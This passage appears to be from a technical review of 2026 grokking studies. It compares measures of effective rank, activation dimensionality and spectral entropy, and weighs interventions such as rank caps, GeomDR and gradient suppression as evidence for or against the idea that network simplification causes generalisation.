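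In the MLP that Mehendale and Chopra trained alongside the transformer, by contrast, effective rank stayed near 116 while the network learned to generalise. It began to fall noticeably only about 6,400 steps after the onset of generalisation. The size of this late fall depended on a tiny constant in the optimiser, AdamW. The optimiser divides each update by an estimate of the weight's typical gradient plus this constant, which prevents division by zero. Late in training, most gradients were smaller than the constant, so the constant determined how far the weights moved.

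When Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000 with a constant of $10^{-6}$, the effective rank ended at 118, compared with 105 for the usual $10^{-8}$ and 95 for $10^{-9}$. Test accuracy was 100% in every case. Stronger weight decay also reduced the fall in rank to 0.5%, but hardly changed when the MLP grokked. The late fall in rank therefore did not cause the MLP to generalise.

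### Counting directions by accuracy

Effective rank describes a whole matrix, including parts that may not affect the network's answers. Researchers therefore often count how many singular directions a network needs by deleting the weakest ones until test accuracy drops. Mehendale and Chopra warn that this count can fall even when the network's outputs depend on as many directions as before.

The reason is the margin, the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and deleting some directions lowers it by 0.3. The network now gets the example wrong. If the margin later grows to 0.5, the same deletion still lowers it by 0.3, but the answer stays right. Judged by accuracy, those directions have become unnecessary, although the outputs still depend on them.

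Mehendale and Chopra therefore also counted the directions needed to keep the outputs themselves within 10% of their original values. In the MLP's first weight matrix, which has 128 directions, the two counts told different stories:

| Step | Median margin | Directions needed for 99% of test accuracy | Directions needed to keep outputs within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 0.025 | 119 | 122 |
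| 20,000 | 0.470 | 65 | 122 |
| 100,000 | 0.611 | 89 | 127 |

An untrained MLP needs 116 directions by the stricter count, so by this measure training never simplified the matrix at all.

In the transformer, the stricter count did fall. The outputs depended on 27 to 53 directions in each of the four matrices studied three thousand steps before the onset, and on 11 to 17 at the onset. Mehendale and Chopra call this narrowing subspace crystallization. In three of the matrices, it was half complete 740 to 960 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was about 60% and the network was removing its memorising components in the cleanup stage. The generalising circuit had formed about a thousand steps earlier.

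According to Mehendale and Chopra, *Geometric compression in grokking* (Lei and Xu, 2026) also describes construction followed by compression. Lei and Xu tracked the network's Jacobian, which measures how strongly each output responds to small changes in each input.

### Capping the rank from the start

The finished transformer needs about 13 directions in the MLP block's input matrix and about 8 in its embedding. If having few directions causes generalisation, a network limited to 16 directions from the start should generalise sooner.

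The input matrix has 128 rows and 512 columns. Mehendale and Chopra capped its rank at 16 by writing it as the product of a 128 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 512 matrix. Factorisation alone affects training, because gradient descent adjusts two matrices that are multiplied together, and weight decay on them acts as a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values. The factorised control has the same form but an inner dimension of 128, which does not limit the rank.

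The MLP results show why this control matters. The ordinary network grokked after about 12,500 steps, the control after 1,700 and a network capped at rank 32 after 4,100. The cap seems to make grokking three times faster when compared with the ordinary network, but it makes grokking about two and a half times slower than in the control.

In the transformer, rewriting the matrices delayed grokking even without a cap. The ordinary network took 10,500 steps on average, and the factorised networks gave these results:

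| Inner dimension | MLP input: runs that grokked | MLP input: mean onset | Embedding: runs that grokked | Embedding: mean onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | n/a |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | n/a |

The averages leave out the runs that failed, so the lower averages in some capped rows do not mean that a cap helped. A cap of 32 on the MLP input made no difference, and tighter caps made grokking later or less reliable. Caps on the embedding were worse, and 15 of those 20 runs failed. Each setting had only five runs, so noise probably explains why a cap of 24 on the embedding did better than a cap of 32. Some of the failed runs may only have been slow, since training stopped at step 25,000 and the embedding control needed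 18,050 steps on average.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a network generalises as soon as its weights have few enough directions. They are weaker evidence about whether losing directions late in training helps, because a cap also applies while the network is still building its generalising circuit, and a network may need more directions to find a solution than to store it. Weight decay on the control's two factors also pushed it towards low rank, and its matrix ended with an effective rank between 8 and 12, like those of the capped networks.

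In the MLP, Mehendale and Chopra also tried directly penalising the sum of the singular values, which needs no rewriting. The penalty reduced the effective rank from 116 to 79 by step 11,500, but delayed grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200. This MLP was trained with squared error, which requires it to reproduce every frequency in the target outputs. Its solution therefore uses nearly all the available directions, and the penalty worked against this by favouring low rank.

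### Penalising extra dimensions in the activations

Kazanskii's method, Geometric Dimensionality Regularization (GeomDR), acts on activations instead of weights. For each hidden layer, it takes the representations of the training examples, subtracts their average and finds how much they vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If these variances are $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$, the effective dimensionality is

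$$D=\frac{\big(\sum_i\mu_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\mu_i^2}.$$

Four equal variances give a dimensionality of 4, while variances of 16, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.4. The effective rank of the second set would be about 3.2, because it uses singular values, which are in the ratio 4:1:1:1. The two measures can therefore give different estimates of how far a network has simplified, even for the same activations.

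GeomDR leaves the $d^*$ strongest directions alone and penalises the variance in all the others:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda(t)\sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{j>d^*}\mu_j.$$

In the main MLP experiment, the penalty was off for the first 2,000 steps, so that the network could fit its training data, and then rose to full strength over 333 steps. Kazanskii counted a network as having grokked when it had perfect training accuracy and at least 99.9% test accuracy on ten successive checks. The best settings gave these average times:

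| Network | Task | Steps without GeomDR | Steps with GeomDR | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Addition modulo 97 | 362,100 | 6,900 | 52 times |
| MLP | Division modulo 97 | 330,900 | 8,400 | 39 times |
| MLP | Rearranging five objects | 300,200 | 12,800 | 23 times |
| Transformer | Addition modulo 97 | 66,400 | 33,000 | 2.0 times |
| Transformer | Division modulo 97 | 89,400 | 48,700 | 1.8 times |
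| Transformer | Rearranging five objects | 72,600 | 48,900 | 1.5 times |

Much of the 52-fold speed-up comes from the baseline's low weight decay of 0.1. With weight decay of 1.0, the MLPs grokked after 27,200 steps on average without GeomDR, which reduces the speed-up to about fourfold. Even this may overstate the usual difference, because the five runs with stronger weight decay had a standard deviation of 43,900 steps, which implies at least one very slow run. If the other four took the same time as one another, they needed only about 5,000 to 8,000 steps, much like the networks with GeomDR. In that case, GeomDR made grokking more reliable than well-chosen weight decay did, but usually not much faster.

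The same problem has affected other claims. Grokfast, a method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient, was reported to speed up grokking 50-fold. *a simple method for accelerating grokking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the baseline in that comparison had no weight decay and took about 40,000 steps. The post's own baseline with weight decay took about 2,000. In Kazanskii's experiments, Grokfast barely changed the average time to grok, and none of the five networks trained with both methods grokked.

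The headline figures also come from the best settings in a search. On the MLP rearrangement task, the sweeps over target dimensionality and starting time used a weaker penalty than the best one. They gave averages between 149,000 and 274,000 steps, at most about a twofold improvement. In most of these settings, some runs never grokked.

GeomDR helped a transformer of width 32 learn addition but hindered wider ones. At widths 64 and 128, only three of ten networks grokked with it, while all ten did without it. Kazanskii attributes this to the fixed target of four dimensions, which may be too low for wider transformers. GeomDR did help narrow MLPs. With 32 or 64 neurons per layer, all ten networks with GeomDR grokked after about 20,000 steps, while none of the ten ordinary networks grokked within 500,000. This difference is large, but the ordinary networks again had weaker weight decay.

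### Does GeomDR work by reducing dimensions?

MLPs learning addition took about 7,000 steps to grok with a target of either 16 or 64 dimensions, and 15,000 to 18,000 steps with targets of 2, 4 or 8. If having fewer dimensions caused grokking, one would expect tighter targets to help until they became too tight for the solution, but 16 worked no better than 64. After the penalty switched on, effective dimensionality fell sharply and then recovered, with a larger recovery at higher targets, while the accuracy curves stayed similar. Kazanskii takes this as a sign that suppressing spare directions matters more than reaching a particular dimensionality.

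The penalty also depends on the size of the activations. Halving every activation cuts the penalty by three quarters without changing the effective dimensionality. Kazanskii's transformers rescale their representations to a standard size after the point where the penalty applies, so they could shrink the penalised activations without changing their predictions. The MLPs rescale theirs before that point, but networks can usually adjust the resulting size. GeomDR may therefore work partly by shrinking activations and the weights that produce them. A penalty on the total variance in all directions would be a natural control, playing the same role as Mehendale and Chopra's factorised network, but Kazanskii compared GeomDR only with weight decay and Grokfast.

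The timing evidence has a similar weakness. Kazanskii reports that effective dimensionality collapsed before grokking in every run. He defines collapse as the first step at which the effective dimensionality of the deepest hidden layer falls below half its starting value. The detailed timings cover MLPs learning addition. In the ordinary networks, collapse came at about step 19,000 and grokking at about step 283,000. With GeomDR and a target of 16, collapse came at step 3,900 and grokking at step 6,900.

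A gap of 264,000 steps shows that the collapse was not enough to make an ordinary network generalise promptly. The collapse could partly reflect the loss of random starting structure. A similar rule, such as the first fall below 70% of the starting value, would have placed compression well before grokking in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, because the first of their two falls was unrelated to generalisation. Kazanskii also describes a sharp drop in dimensionality close to the grokking transition, which the halfway rule misses. The analysis leaves out the one ordinary network that never grokked, so it cannot show whether networks that never grok also collapse.

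### Blocking the fall

A different test is to stop a network from simplifying and see whether it still generalises. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tries this in a one-layer transformer. It measures the entropy of the variance shares in the network's final representations, divided by its maximum, so that 1 means equal variance in every direction and 0 means all the variance lies in one. In a 128-dimensional representation, a score of 0.61 corresponds to about 19 equally used directions.

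In all ten ordinary runs, the entropy score fell below about 0.61 before the network reached 99% test accuracy, by an average of 1,020 steps. Truong and colleagues then mixed representations during training to keep the entropy high, which delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. When they also rescaled the weights to match the norms in ordinary runs, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps, so a change in the weight norm cannot explain it.

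However, mixing representations may also scramble information the network needs for its answers, and matching the norm does not control for that. In the second experiment, 28 of the 30 networks still grokked eventually. Truong and colleagues also found that entropy fell in MLPs that never grokked. They conclude that the fall is necessary but not sufficient for generalisation in their setting, and do not claim to have established full causation.

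This result is compatible with Mehendale and Chopra's rank-cap results. A network might need to concentrate its activations at some point to generalise, and still gain nothing from having low-rank weights at the start.

### A simple path through weight space

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, examined whether a network's weights follow a simple path through training. Xu recorded a transformer's attention weights every 100 steps, subtracted their starting values and looked for the directions in which they had moved. In the networks that grokked, a single direction accounted for 68% to 83% of the variation in each weight matrix's path.

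This does not constrain the rank of the weights themselves. A matrix could move in a straight line from $W_0$ to $W_0+D$, where $D$ has full rank, and keep full rank throughout.

Xu also measured how curved the loss surface was around the path. Xu updated the weights on one batch of examples and then another, repeated this in the reverse order, and compared the results. On a surface with a constant slope, the order doesn't matter. The gap between the two results began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. It also grew 30- to 50-fold in networks trained on two operations for which they never generalised, so an increase does not guarantee grokking.

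Xu suppressed the part of the gradient that pointed out of the low-dimensional subspace containing the training path. This prevented grokking, and stronger suppression had a larger effect. Artificially increasing the curvature had no effect. Xu concludes that movement out of the subspace is necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

On this account, the network has to escape confinement to a few directions, which is almost the reverse of simplification causing generalisation. But the test is blunt. The subspace has about two dozen directions in a network with some 290,000 weights, so suppressing everything outside it removes nearly all the ways the network could change. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu found that removing less than 10% of the gradient outside the subspace stopped networks from grokking on several tasks at once. This result is harder to explain as a general loss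 of learning ability, although networks with two tasks partly recovered when Xu removed much more.

The same study gives a direct reason to doubt that a simpler path helps. Among transformers learning three operations, those trained without weight decay never generalised, even though they followed a more one-dimensional path than those that grokked. One direction accounted for 70% to 80% of the variation in their paths, compared with 50% to 55% for the networks that grokked.

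### Pushing token representations apart

*The Geometric Origin of Grokking*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an intervention that seems to do the opposite of GeomDR. It adds a loss term called R2G (Repel-to-Grokking), which pushes the representations of different tokens apart. In modular arithmetic, the tokens include the numbers being added. The paper reports that R2G made networks much more likely to generalise on mathematical and language tasks, including in runs that would otherwise have failed. It attributes the effect to changes in the angles between representations.

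Many points can all be far apart only if they spread over many directions, so repulsion on its own should favour more dimensions. R2G and GeomDR could still both help, because R2G spreads out tokens while GeomDR reduces the variation among whole examples in the hidden layers. Mehendale and Chopra found that caps on the embedding, where a transformer first represents its tokens, did the most harm. In the transformer that Liu and colleagues studied in 2022, the embeddings also used more and more dimensions until the network generalised. Token representations may need extra dimensions to reorganise, even if later layers benefit from discarding spare ones.

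### Early signals that do not predict grokking

Some researchers have studied how networks construct a solution instead of how they simplify it. Sivasankar withdrew the causal claim about neurons' agreement on a frequency partly because the intervention behind it had never changed that agreement. In the repeated experiments, the time at which neurons agreed was also a poor predictor of when a particular network would grok (rank correlation 0.18).

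Agreement also came before grokking more often on some tasks than on others. In multiplication modulo 59 and 97, agreement lasting at least 500 steps began between memorisation and grokking in 35 of 40 networks. With a modulus of 113, this happened in 12 of 20.

Mehendale and Chopra found a similar problem with a measure of how closely each neuron or embedding dimension follows a single frequency. The measure rose before the onset in nearly all the transformers that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that never grokked and in all five MLPs trained on random labels. Without such comparisons, either measure could have looked like an early step towards generalisation.

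### How far the results conflict

The studies disagree less about timing than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different events:

| Study | Quantity | Event | Timing | Test accuracy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | Effective rank of MLP input weights | Steepest fall | 905 steps after | 95% |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | Directions of the same weights that the outputs depend on | Fall half complete | 862 steps before | 95% |
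| Truong and colleagues, transformer | Entropy of final representations | Falls below about 0.61 | 1,020 steps before | 99% |
| Kazanskii, MLP | Dimensionality of deepest hidden layer | Falls below half its starting value | 264,000 steps before | 99.9% |

The first two rows describe the same matrix in the same 29 runs, so the choice of measure alone can determine whether compression comes before or after the onset. A higher accuracy threshold also makes a fall in the measure more likely to come first. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, test accuracy was already near 60% about a thousand steps before it reached 95%. A signal that comes 1,020 steps before 99% accuracy could also appear when a network has already learned much of the rule.

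Weights and activations can also simplify separately. Suppose a layer's weight matrix copies all 128 of its inputs unchanged, so its effective rank is 128, the maximum. If the previous layer's outputs come to vary in only two directions, this layer's activations will too, while the rank of its weights stays at 128.

The disagreement about cause is harder to settle, because each of these interventions tests a different claim. A rank cap restricts the weights from the first step, whereas GeomDR lets the network memorise first and then constrains its activations. For MLPs learning addition, Kazanskii found that GeomDR worked best when it started between steps 2,000 and 4,000, and that starting it at step 500 tripled the average time to grok. Restricting a network too early may hinder it from building a solution, which would help explain why Mehendale and Chopra's caps did not speed up grokking.

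Interventions can also speed up grokking without making a network simpler. Rewriting the MLP's first matrix as a product, with no limit on its rank, made the network grok in less than a seventh of the time. The effective rank dipped, then rose from about 77 to 106 by the time the network generalised. Prieto and colleagues nearly eliminated the delay before generalisation by removing the part of the gradient that only scales up the weights. A speed-up under GeomDR is therefore weak evidence that low dimensionality caused it.

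Weight decay remains the largest difference between the two main studies. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers had a weight decay of 1.0, while most of Kazanskii's networks had 0.1. Among Kazanskii's main comparisons, only the one with a transformer learning rearrangements used 1.0, and it showed the smallest speed-up, from 72,600 to 48,900 steps. That speed-up could easily be due to chance, because there were five runs on each side and the standard deviation in the ordinary networks was 33,000 steps.
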